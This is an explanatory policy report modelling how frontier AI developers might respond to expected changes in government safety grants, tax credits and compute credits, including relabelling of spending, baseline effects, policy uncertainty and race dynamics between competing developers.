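# How AI developers respond to expected changes in government safety subsidies, and whether governments can commit to fixed schedules

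## What governments fund, what developers report, and why the evidence is indirect

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. It covers testing models for dangerous abilities, defending them against misuse, and alignment, the effort to make a system act as the people running it intend. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, do much of this research themselves. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In recent years governments have begun to pay for some of this research. A safety subsidy is a government grant, tax credit or compute credit given on condition that the recipient does safety work.

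The argument for subsidizing safety is that a developer keeps much of the profit from a more powerful model, while the public bears most of the damage if the model goes badly wrong. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times as much in making systems powerful as in making them safe. A subsidy makes safety work cheaper for the labs.

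The effect of a subsidy depends partly on how developers expect it to change. A company has a reason to delay spending until a new credit starts, or to spend sooner if a credit is about to lapse. Research teams take years to build, so a government that wants them built has to convince companies that its support will last through elections and budget cuts. Because officials pay for what a company declares, the company can respond by changing its research, its paperwork, or both.

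### Grants, tax credits and compute credits

A grant pays the agreed costs of a project that officials have chosen. The main British example is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds outside research. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a grant covers all eligible costs: pay for staff whose hours are supported by a full audit trail, minor equipment, licences for software, data or computing, travel, and some overheads. It excludes lobbying, staff training and equipment meant to outlast the project. The funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on milestones, and can ask for part of the money back if the project collapses without a good reason.

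A company claiming a tax credit chooses its own projects without advance approval, adds up the spending that fits a legal definition, and subtracts a percentage of that total from its tax bill. AI companies in the United States can already claim an ordinary research credit, worth up to 20% of qualifying spending above a base amount, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. Some safety research presumably already earns this credit without being labeled as safety research. The definition of qualifying spending can also be broad. South Korea's credit for AI research covers cloud computing fees and, since a recent change, purchased training data, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Training Data Now Eligible for Tax Credits*.

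A compute credit is a prepaid allowance of cloud computing or model use that the holder cannot turn into cash. Credits suit safety work because many experiments need more computing than a university can afford. But they cannot pay salaries, and a cloud company that gives away spare capacity probably gives up much less than their face value, so adding them to cash pound for pound overstates the total. Public computing without a safety condition does not count as a safety subsidy. For example, the national research funder UKRI is putting up to £250 million into cloud capacity for British researchers in general.

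### Developers as donors

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* listed grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, and investment from private venture funds. Awards start at £50,000, and most projects run for six to 24 months. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the 60 winners and said the fund had grown to £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 per project. The institute described three of the recipients: LawZero (a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio), a group of economists from Yale and MIT, and a team at Stanford.

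Companies may apply, but only some of the project's funders accept them, and British subsidy law sets a low limit on funding. An organisation that sells goods or services may become ineligible once it has received more than £315,000 in public grants of this type over three fiscal years. That sum might matter to a start-up but seems unlikely to change anything at a frontier developer.

The large developers are contributors to the project rather than recipients. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund and nearly eighteen times the ceiling for enterprises. Anthropic and Amazon backed the project from the start, and Microsoft joined in February 2026. Developers also contributed on a larger scale in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out £100 million of public money for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside up to £200 million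 in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' contribution is nominally up to twice the government's. The British record is therefore some evidence of how developers give, but it shows very little about how they would behave if a government were paying them.

The AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000, is open only to academics and non-profits. According to the institute's *Grants* page, applicants should propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Officials can judge whether a university team with no other money meets that condition. This is much harder to judge for a developer that already employs safety researchers, which is one reason tax credits usually rely on a mechanical comparison with past spending.

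Tax credits for AI safety work are so far mainly proposals. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the technology advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a 25% credit for safety and security research. Axios (2025) reported that the group began pressing Republicans in March 2025 to include the credit in that year's budget package. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a safety research credit, incentives for consumers who choose secure AI products, and a way to recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers.

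The closest example in an actual tax code is Korean. *Expanded AI Tax Benefits* (Asia Business Daily, 2025) describes the government's July 2025 plan, which gives research credits of 30–40% to medium-sized and large companies, and 40–50% to small ones, for a list of AI technologies. The list includes "human-centered AI", meaning techniques that help people understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. It also includes generative models and autonomous agents at the same rates, so a Korean developer has no tax reason to pass off ordinary model-building as explainability research or to do more explainability research.

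### What a developer can report

Reported safety activity is whatever a developer declares as safety work, including spending, computing time, staff, tests and publications. Real safety activity is the work itself, however the accounts classify it. The two can differ without anyone lying. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer in one respect and also easier to sell, so an honest accountant could record the salary as safety or commercial spending. The qualifying areas in the American proposal range from defence against attacks to data privacy and human–AI collaboration, and a large developer probably already employs teams that fit one of them. Relabelling means declaring such existing spending as the subsidised kind without changing the work.

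Computing time looks like the most reliable of these measures because chip-hours can be counted, but the best-known pledge of it was reportedly unclear and unmet. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, which was meant to work out how to control the most dangerous kinds of future AI. Within a year the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and the company had disbanded it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the work who said the team never got the promised amount. According to Quartz, managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and one insider said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% or 5% a year for four years. With a constant stock of chips, those readings would total 80% and 20% of one year's capacity. In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed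 the New Yorker's finding that the team had received around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

These figures come from insiders and journalists, and nobody outside OpenAI has checked them against allocation records. Still, Leike complained publicly when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and 1–2% is well below even the 5% reading of the pledge. No subsidy depended on the pledge. If a government had been paying developers according to the share of computing they declared, its officials would have had a headline number but no agreed period, computing total or grade of chip to check it against.

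Test results have a different weakness, which is that safety tests may measure little beyond general ability. To examine this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, took 26 chat models and combined each model's scores on twelve ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. This score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differ most, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test, where 100% means that the two rankings agree exactly.

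On around half of the safety tests, ranking models by safety score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by general capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 82% for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral judgements. A developer could have raised both scores just by training a bigger model. Other tests did not have this problem. More capable models tended to be somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules, with correlations between −28% and −43%. On a test that rewards models for lacking knowledge useful in biological weapons, the correlation with capability was −87.5%.

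That study tested models from the generation of Meta's Llama 3, so its exact correlations are out of date. Ren and colleagues also analyzed tests and did not measure motives. They list grant applications among the sources of "safetywashing", their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress, and they say that papers from well-known safety teams tend to count as safety research because of who wrote them. Both claims are plausible, but the paper does not count cases of either.

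What a test score measures can depend on which models are compared. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, can isolate that quality when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Across different language models, it mostly tracks accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%. A subsidy for better scores from one model generation to the next would therefore largely reward growth that developers had planned anyway. Paying for gains on a fixed model would avoid much of that waste.

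### The dates that matter

Expectations about a subsidy attach to particular dates.

| Date | What happens | Why a developer watches it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The government makes its plan public | Developers can start to act on the plan, though its terms may still change |
| Enactment | Legislators pass the law, or a funder signs the agreement | The terms become binding, at least until someone amends them |
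| Effective date | Spending starts to qualify | Spending before this date earns nothing |
| Baseline year | Spending in this year sets the level that later spending must exceed | Each extra pound spent now raises the bar |
| Sunset | Support ends unless legislators renew it | Spending after this date earns nothing |

The Korean government published its detailed list of AI technologies on 31 July 2025, and KoreaTechDesk reported that the credits would apply retroactively to spending after 1 January of that year. Companies that expect backdating have no reason to delay research while the legislature deliberates, but the state also pays for seven months of work that companies did before they could read the list. Asia Business Daily's *Tax Law Amendment Including Increased Semiconductor Tax Credit Rate Passes Finance Committee* reports that an earlier amendment postponed the end of the research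 credits by two years, to 2029. Companies may reasonably expect another extension, which would weaken their incentive to do research before the credits expire.

Grant programmes have less fixed schedules. In February 2026 the UK government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second Alignment Project round would open that summer. By August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

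### The kinds of evidence

Observing directly how developers respond would require a safety subsidy large enough to matter to a frontier developer, a change in it that the developer expected, and a measure of real safety activity before and after. So far there has been no such case. Even the figures in current lobbying for AI credits are forecasts. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade body techUK, cites an estimate that a credit for open-source AI would raise British research spending in that field from £694 million to £871 million a year. The autumn 2026 Budget did not include the credit. The available evidence is all indirect. Formal models work out what a profit-seeking developer, or a government tempted to break its word, would do, and their results depend on their assumptions. Laboratory experiments record how people behave when good performance leads to tougher terms, but the people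 are volunteers in simple games. Tax records cover real companies reporting research under changing credits, mostly in other industries, and do not show how much of the reported research was new. Investment figures around announced subsidy dates track turbines and factories, which are easier to count than safety research. Past multi-year subsidies show how often governments kept their schedules, but in fields that move more slowly than AI. The AI policy record since 2023 covers the relevant companies and governments, but it contains only a handful of events, several of them at nearly the same time.

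## Models of a developer that expects a subsidy to change

A developer does some safety work without any subsidy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build on an AI system and bear costs when it goes wrong. They pay more for access to a safer system, so the developer recovers part of its safety spending through higher fees. A subsidy in that model raises both safety investment and profits, at public expense. To show what happens when the developer expects the subsidy to start, change or end, the model would have to cover several years and let the developer choose how much other spending to relabel as safety work.

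### One year at one rate

Suppose a developer spends $40m a year on real safety work without a subsidy. It stops there because the last dollar brings it one dollar of benefit, in fees, avoided lawsuits or reputation. Each additional $1m lowers the benefit of the last dollar by 2.5 cents, to 75 cents at $50m. If the government offers a 25% tax credit on reported safety spending, a dollar of safety work costs the developer 75 cents, so the developer raises its spending to $50m.

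The developer can also relabel other spending, such as a product team's salaries, as safety research. This takes staff time and legal advice, and an auditor may reject the claim. The developer relabels the easiest cases first, so suppose the cost of relabelling another dollar also rises by 2.5 cents with each million relabelled. The developer stops when that cost reaches 25 cents, at $10m. Its reported spending has risen from $40m to $60m, but only $10m of the increase is extra research, for which the government has paid $15m.

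In symbols, real spending *s* and relabelled spending *m* satisfy

B′(s) = 1 − c and K′(m) = c

where *c* is the credit rate, B′ is the benefit of the last dollar of research and K′ is the cost of relabelling the last dollar. A higher rate raises both kinds of spending. The split between them depends on K′, which nobody has measured for AI safety. If the cost rose by only 1 cent per million, the developer would relabel $25m, and the same $10m of extra research would cost the government $18.75m.

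The assumed response of real spending is in line with Hall's *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s* (1993), which found that when the after-tax price of research fell by 1%, American manufacturers' research spending rose by roughly 1% in the short run. Firms reported these figures themselves, so they may include some relabelling too.

### A rate that changes on a known date

So far, only the current year's subsidy rate matters to the developer. Expected changes in the rate begin to matter once the developer can move some projects from one year to another. At an assumed discount rate of 10%, a dollar next year is worth 91 cents today.

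If a 25% credit begins next year, a developer that postpones a dollar of spending until then earns a credit worth 22.7 cents today, discounted at 10% (25 ÷ 1.1). It will postpone every project for which a year's delay costs less than that per dollar of spending. Phasing the credit in by five points a year reduces the reward for waiting to less than 5 cents on the dollar in any one year, but the incentive to wait then lasts five years.

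A dollar of research costs the developer 75 cents in the last year before the credit expires. In today's money, the same research would cost 91 cents one year after expiry, 83 cents after two years, and 75.1 cents after three. If hurrying cost nothing, the developer would therefore pull forward about three years' worth of movable projects, and a slump of similar length would follow.

Increasing research spending quickly is probably expensive. Hall points out that at least half of a typical research budget is the pay of scientists and engineers, whom a company cannot hire and let go from year to year without losing much of what they know. She includes this in an investment model as an adjustment cost. Without that cost, research must return about 23% a year before tax to be worth doing. With a cost of the size her data suggest, it must return 58%. A company facing such a cost prefers to build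 up research smoothly, and she concludes that a short-lived credit is unlikely to be a cost-effective way to increase research.

Relabelling has no such penalty, because a company can reclassify a team quickly. Reported activity should therefore change more and faster than real activity around a known date. Postponing a project is also easier than speeding one up, because it doesn't require hiring anyone. A credit announced long before it starts could then cause a real drop in safety work beforehand, while an expiring credit could cause a rise in reported safety work that is mostly relabelling.

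A dip in safety work matters more when AI is advancing quickly. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing between stronger models, safety research and customers. In his reference scenario, which he takes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the dangerous period runs from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and lasts 18 months. Safety work is most valuable early in that period because the knowledge gained reduces the danger in every later month. Developers that delayed safety work for the first year while waiting for a credit to start would lose two-thirds of the period. The scenario rests on judgments about risk rather than estimates, but it shows why a one-year gap that would hardly matter in most industries might matter here.

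### The ARI proposal, read two ways

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) set out its 25% credit in a two-page memo in March 2025. Eight areas of research would qualify: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy and human–AI collaboration. A claimant would have to publish its findings, redacted where security required it, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models grow. ARI proposed that the credit expire after ten years, to give companies time to plan and to prompt a review.

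In the model, relabelling is easy because the eight areas are broad. The duty to publish makes it somewhat harder, since a product team's work has to lead to a paper if its salaries are to count, though publishing also gives rivals the findings. The risk policy should cost the leading companies almost nothing. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's own explanation of the plan, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had one.

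The condition with the largest effect on timing is that qualifying investments must exceed the previous year's. The memo calls this a maintenance-of-effort provision but does not specify whether the credit applies to all qualifying investment or only to the increase. Haykel writes that the condition is meant to reward new investment rather than subsidize existing work, which suggests that only the increase counts. But in his worked example, a fictional developer spends $40m and receives a credit of 25% of the full $40m, with no mention of the previous year's spending. Axios likewise described exceeding the previous year's investment as a requirement to qualify, which also fits a credit on the full amount.

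#### If only the increase earns credit

Under this reading, an extra dollar of reported spending earns 25 cents this year. It also raises next year's baseline by a dollar and so costs the developer 25 cents of credit next year. The effective marginal rate is what the dollar earns after counting that later loss:

effective marginal rate = this year's credit rate − next year's credit rate ÷ (1 + discount rate)

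This assumes that the developer's spending exceeds the baseline every year and that the law sets no cap on the increase. The memo does not mention a cap. The results below are for a 25% credit at a 10% discount rate. The last column treats the credit as exempt income, as Haykel does.

| Year | Credit on all spending, no baseline | Credit on the increase only | Increase only, as exempt income |
|---|---|---|---|
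| Year before launch | 0% | −22.7% | −4.8% |
| Years one to nine | 25% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Year ten | 25% | 25% | 5.3% |
| After the sunset | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the year before launch, a developer loses almost 23 cents for each dollar of safety spending it reports, because that spending raises the baseline used to calculate the later credit. With the responses assumed earlier, a $40m programme would shrink by about $9m that year. The developer would also reverse its usual relabelling and report safety staff as product staff. The credit would add less than $1m of real research in an ordinary year and about $10m in the tenth year, if the developer could hire enough people.

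The ordinary rate is low because of how the yearly credits add up. As long as reported spending never falls, the credits over ten years total 25% of the difference between spending in the last year and spending in the year before launch. A developer that permanently raises its safety budget by $10m in the first year spends an extra $100m over the decade but collects only one credit of $2.5m. Hall found the same flaw in the original American research credit, which had a moving baseline in the 1980s. Its effective rate then was around 4%, compared with a statutory rate of 20–25%.

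The formula also covers changes in the rate. If legislators announce that a 10% credit will rise to 25% next year, the effective rate this year is −12.7%. If they announce a cut from 25% to 10%, it is +15.9%. A baseline therefore gives developers another reason to delay spending before a rise and hurry it before a cut. One way to prevent the dip in spending before launch is to use a baseline year that closed before the plan was announced, since a developer cannot lower spending it has already reported.

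The assumption of spending above the baseline matters because a developer with flat spending can profit in a different way. If it spends $40m every year, it never earns any credit. If it instead alternates between reporting $20m and $60m, it earns 25% of the $40m increase, or $10m, every second year, and its average spending is still $40m. The memo has no rule that would take money back for the low years. The developer could do this without changing its research, by paying a two-year cloud bill in one year or by moving borderline projects in and out of the safety budget.

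A subsidy for increases in safety spending pays fast-growing developers for growth they had already planned. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33bn in the first half of 2025 to $8.95bn in the first half of 2026. If its safety spending grew at the same pace, 74% of each year's total would count as an increase. The company would receive 18.5% of its safety budget, but one more dollar of safety research would earn it only 2.3 cents.

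A cap would reduce that windfall but could make the incentive negative. The American credit of the 1980s limited the eligible increase to half of the current year's spending. If ARI's credit had that rule, a developer over the cap this year that expected to be under it next year would earn 12.5 cents on an extra dollar spent now and lose 22.7 cents later, an effective rate of about −10%.

The effective rate is different for developers that owe no tax. Suppose a loss-making company could carry its unused credits forward, as American firms could with the research credit. The 25 cents it earns this year and the 25 cents it loses next year would then both affect its tax bill in the same later year, when it first owes tax. They would cancel exactly, so the effective rate would be zero until then. Haykel suggests that credits for companies operating at a loss could be refundable, transferable or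 tradeable. A refund would bring the rate back up to 2.3%.

#### If passing last year's total earns credit on everything

Now suppose that a developer that spends more than it did last year gets a subsidy of 25% of its whole programme's cost. A company that spent $40m last year and spends $40m again receives nothing. If it spends $40.1m, it receives just over $10m. This is a notch, a threshold at which a tiny change in reported activity brings a large jump in subsidy.

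The cheapest response is to raise reported spending slightly each year. A developer that raises it by $100,000 a year for ten years collects about $101m in subsidies. Its reported spending totals $5.5m more than if it had stayed at $40m a year, and it could easily cover that difference by relabelling other spending as safety spending.

Larger increases can be unprofitable. Suppose the developer has a one-off $20m safety project. It earns $5m of extra credit that year. The next year its spending returns to its usual level and falls short of the new $60m bar, so it loses about $10m. After discounting, the project has cost it roughly $4m in subsidy. Economists call this a ratchet effect, in which someone holds back today because good performance will bring tougher terms tomorrow. A developer in this position has an incentive to keep a reserve of borderline projects and declare a few each year.

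A fall in spending makes relabelling very attractive. If the developer's real programme shrinks from $40m to $36m, it must relabel just over $4m of other spending to keep a $10m credit. Each relabelled dollar therefore earns about $2.50, compared with 25 cents in the one-year model.

The dip before launch largely disappears under this reading, because a developer with steady spending needs only a trivial rise to qualify. Developers would therefore either cut reported safety spending before the credit began or gradually raise it for years afterwards, depending on which reading legislators chose.

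#### What the credit would be worth

In ARI's own illustration, the credit is worth much less than its name suggests. Matrix has $1bn of income, and Haykel describes $10m of that as the "tax-exempt portion". Exempting $10m from the 21% federal corporate tax saves $2.1m, or about 5% of the $40m programme, whereas an ordinary $10m tax credit would cut the tax bill by the full $10m. Haykel offers the exemption as one example of how the credit might work, so ARI may not have settled on it, but a developer planning a budget would need to know whether it applies.

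Matrix is also small. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $10m on computing and infrastructure about every five hours. The company has not published its safety spending, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that the draft prospectus for its share sale gave no figure. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly disclose how they divide their computing. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reported the company's own published figure, which was that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

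Gan concludes from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic's research share is close to that, and if the July week was typical, a crude estimate is that its safety computing would cost about $800m a year and the notch would be worth nearly $200m. That would be enough to justify tax planning, even in a company of this size.

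The 6% also depends on a classification rule. Anthropic counted computing that served safety and capability equally as capability work, which is the cautious choice for a company that wants people to believe its figure. No subsidy depended on the figure. Under a credit with a baseline, a company would profit by applying the cautious rule in the year before the credit's launch and a generous one afterwards. The amount this could add to reported spending depends on the size of the shared category, which Anthropic has not disclosed. If that category were as large as the safety category, the reported share could rise from 6% to 12% with no change in the research.

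### When the change is uncertain

Developers rarely know what legislators will do. In the increase-only version of the ARI credit, doubt about its survival makes the credit more effective in the short run, because an extra dollar spent this year reduces next year's credit only if the credit still exists. If the developer sees a 10% chance of repeal, the effective rate in an ordinary year rises from 2.3% to 4.5%. The 25% rate in year ten applies only if the developer believes that the credit will end. With an even chance of renewal, the rate is 13.6%. When ARI began lobbying, a developer that gave the plan a one-in-ten chance of becoming law the next year had an effective rate of −2.3%, too small to give it much reason to cut spending.

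Without a baseline, the effect of doubt depends on when the support arrives. Suppose a safety project costs $100m, none of it recoverable, and is worth $110m to the developer, so doing it today without a subsidy yields a profit of $10m. If legislators will decide next year whether to introduce a 25% credit on new projects, a developer that waits will make $35m if they approve it and $10m if they don't. With a 10% discount rate, waiting is better whenever the chance of a credit exceeds 4%, or 12% if the project is worth $130m. These thresholds assume that the developer loses only a year's interest on the profit by waiting, and a developer worried about rivals would expect to lose more. Even a small chance of a subsidy can therefore delay work that would have gone ahead without one.

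The possibility of a cut has the opposite effect on the same project. If the 25% credit exists today but may be withdrawn, the developer earns $35m by starting now and can only lose by waiting. A developer that had planned to wait, for example for cheaper computing, has a reason to start early.

Economic models show that uncertainty about policy can either delay investment or speed it up. Stokey's *Wait-and-See Investment Options Under Policy Uncertainty* models a firm that is unsure about a single coming change in tax policy. The firm stops investing until the uncertainty is resolved, then carries out the projects it had postponed, which produces a temporary boom. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, argue that tax uncertainty can speed up investment. Prices fluctuate continually, which makes firms cautious, but tax rates tend to stay constant for years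 and then jump, so a firm's expectations about the next jump matter a great deal. The two results are compatible because a firm that expects better terms soon will wait, while a firm that expects to lose good terms will invest sooner.

All of this concerns support that the developer receives once and keeps, but much safety support would have to arrive every year to cover researchers' salaries. Fear of a cut to recurring support discourages investment. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, calculated the size of this effect, using methods that Avinash Dixit, Robert Pindyck and others had developed for investments that a firm cannot undo. He wrote about trade and tax reform in poor countries, but the argument applies to any promise of better returns.

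In his model an investor moves capital into the activity that the government favours, paying an entry cost ε per unit of capital. Each year there is a probability π that the government reverses its policy, after which the investor leaves and pays an exit cost θ. The extra return that the investor demands every year, just to make up for the chance of a reversal, is

π × (ε + θ)

If entry and exit together cost three-quarters of the capital, investors need an extra 7.5 percentage points of annual return to offset a 10% yearly chance of reversal, and 15 points to offset a 20% chance. Rodrik assumes that investors are risk-neutral, and risk-averse investors would require a higher premium. For a safety team, the entry costs are recruitment and specialized tools, and the exit costs are severance and abandoned projects. If these also came to three-quarters of the investment, a government that was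 10% likely to cancel each year would have to pay an extra 7.5 cents a year for every dollar invested in the team.

Rodrik's figure of three-quarters was a guess for industrial machinery, and safety research may be quite different. A developer can move an interpretability researcher (someone who studies a model's internal workings) to a product team within weeks. If entry and exit cost a fifth of the investment, a 10% chance of cancellation adds only 2 points. This flexibility has a drawback for the government, because a developer that can easily reassign a safety team is also likely to do so when the subsidy ends. Rodrik notes that sunk costs can keep capital in place after a policy has failed, if leaving costs more than staying. Safety teams with specialized equipment and long projects might outlast a subsidy for that reason.

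Rodrik also warns that a reform can do harm if it replaces a poor but stable policy with a better one that nobody trusts. This does not apply to a safety subsidy that has no baseline, because a developer that distrusts a new grant can ignore it, so at worst the grant has no effect. His argument against gradual reform does apply. When starting costs are high, a small credit may not lead to any hiring, so a credit that is phased in could be too small in its first few years for a developer to build a team.

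A government can partly choose whether its support is one-off or recurring. For example, it can promise that any team founded under the current rules will keep its subsidy for ten years, whatever happens to later applicants. This promise, called grandfathering, lets a developer lock in recurring support by acting now. If the developer believes the promise, fear of a cut leads it to invest sooner instead of deterring it from investing.

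Doubts about whether a reform will last can also be self-fulfilling. In Rodrik's account, investors who respond to a reform lobby to keep it, so the more they invest, the less likely the government is to reverse it. If everyone expects the reform to fail, nobody invests, no lobby forms, and the government drops it. This effect might be weak for AI safety, where a few companies would receive most of the subsidy and each could lobby on its own.

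The effect of uncertainty also depends on which years are generous. Brusco and Glass show that an uncertain tax does less damage if the tax burden is low when a firm's investments are most productive. They estimate that in practice this pattern is worth about as much as a 1% subsidy. A non-refundable safety credit may well have the wrong pattern, because it is worth least to a company that is making losses, which in this industry is often one that is expanding its research quickly.

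### Compute credits

Compute credits raise the same questions of timing, and here the terms of expiry and renewal shape what the holder does.

**Expiry.** Suppose a team receives $12m of computing credits that expire after a year, but has only enough good experiments to use $6m. As the deadline approaches, the team will run almost anything that qualifies, because unused credits will be worthless. Large automated jobs are the easiest way to use the credits quickly, since experiments that require a researcher to think between runs are harder to speed up. The team would report the full $12m of safety computing, but much of it would have little value.

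Without a deadline, the team may hoard its credits for too long. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a dollar of credit buys 43% more next year, which outweighs a 10% discount rate. Credits denominated in dollars therefore reward hoarding when prices are falling. Denominating them in chip-hours removes this incentive, because an hour on today's chip is worth less once better chips arrive. A chip-hour credit with a term of two or three years would avoid the worst of both problems.

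**Allocation by past use.** Funders often give more to developers that used their last allocation in full. Suppose a developer receives 80 hours of computing next year for every 100 it uses this year. Each hour it uses then brings a future allowance worth 73% of an hour today, after discounting, even if the developer learns nothing from the experiment. This encourages waste. The ARI credit has the opposite effect, because last year's spending raises the threshold for receiving the credit and so discourages further spending. A developer that expected the funder to switch from one rule to the other would have reason to change its reported use sharply in the year before the switch.

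Computing poses the larger difficulty because it moves between safety and capability work far more easily than people or laboratories do. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. His reference developer puts 50% of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers.

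Suppose a government gives that developer credits equal to 5% of its total computing, for safety work only. Without breaking any condition or making a false statement, the developer can run its existing safety research on the credits and move the 5% of its own computing that this frees into capability research. Safety research then stays the same, while capability research gets 10% more computing. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the computing it uses, so the frontier would advance about 5% faster. If the developer divided the freed computing between capability research and customers in the usual proportions, the frontier would advance about 2.6% faster. In Gan's framework, capability increases danger and safety research reduces it, so a credit used this way would slightly increase danger.

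Long-term contracts make this kind of displacement more likely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes press reports that Anthropic owes around $450bn under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, and that most of them cannot be cancelled. It has promised to pay Google $111bn and Amazon $110bn whether or not it uses the capacity. A company in that position cannot respond to free computing by buying less, so it will have more in total and will have to decide how to use the extra.

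A shortage of computing also reduces the value of a percentage credit on safety computing. According to Gan, Anthropic's filing says that demand for its computing has historically exceeded supply. In a shortage, each chip-hour spent on safety costs the company what a customer would have paid for it, which is more than the price of the chip-hour. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure costs were 55% of Anthropic's revenue, so each dollar of computing brought in about $1.80. If that average is a fair guide to what the company gives up, a credit of 25 cents per dollar covers only 14% of the real cost of moving computing from customers to safety. A developer with idle capacity would respond much more strongly to the same credit, and one that expected a shortage to ease next year would have a reason to delay its safety runs until then.

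A government could try to prevent displacement by requiring the developer's own safety computing to stay at its earlier level. This is again a baseline, so it gives the developer a reason to report little safety computing before the credits begin. The government would also need to distinguish safety research from capability research, which Gan notes is harder than seeing whether a job is training a model or running one, as cloud providers can. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures such as its computing shares, which would help. Even an accurate share would leave out some safety work, however. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the company considers computing an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on people.

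## Models of competing developers under a subsidy

The models described so far leave out rivals. In a race, a subsidy to one developer also changes how much risk the others take, and cheap computing can lower safety even if every developer does more safety research. This matters most for compute credits, which can work as a general discount on computing because they free the developer's own chips for other uses. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how such a discount affects a race.

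### Cheaper computing in a race

In their model, each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Two formulas turn the computing into results:

performance = B × (performance computing)^β

safety = A × (safety computing)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of research. The exponents α and β measure how much the output of each kind grows with more computing. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the computing doubles the output. θ measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as its performance rises. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer does more safety work.

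"Safety" here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the developers' total performance. The winner collects a fixed prize if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody collects the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

If cheaper computing leads each developer to double both its safety and performance computing, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). The table uses α = β = 0.5 and two developers that each start with odds of 4.

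| Trade-off θ | Change in each developer's odds | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 64% → 68% |
| 1 | × 1 | 64% → 64% |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 64% → 59% |

In the last row, both developers have doubled the computing they use for safety, yet the world is more dangerous. An official who looked only at reported safety activity would count the subsidy as a success.

For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing raises safety only if θ is below α/β, which is 1 in this example. They tested this and their other results by solving the model numerically for many settings, but did not prove them. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, and Ren and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that it differs between kinds of safety.

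### Choosing whom to support

A government could discount computing for just one developer. In the model, a large enough discount makes a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap computing for safety. But unless θ is low, safety first falls as the discount grows, and recovers only when the discount is very large. The recovery also depends on the prize being fixed. A real developer would presumably earn more from a stronger system, so it would have reason to keep spending on performance after its rivals had dropped back.

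Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing, and the government can halve the price of computing for either. When θ is very high, the safest choice is to subsidize neither. When θ is moderately high, subsidizing the stronger developer is best, because a wider lead reduces the pressure on it. When θ is low, neither has much reason to cut corners, and helping the weaker one can be safer if any developer can cause a disaster, not only the winner.

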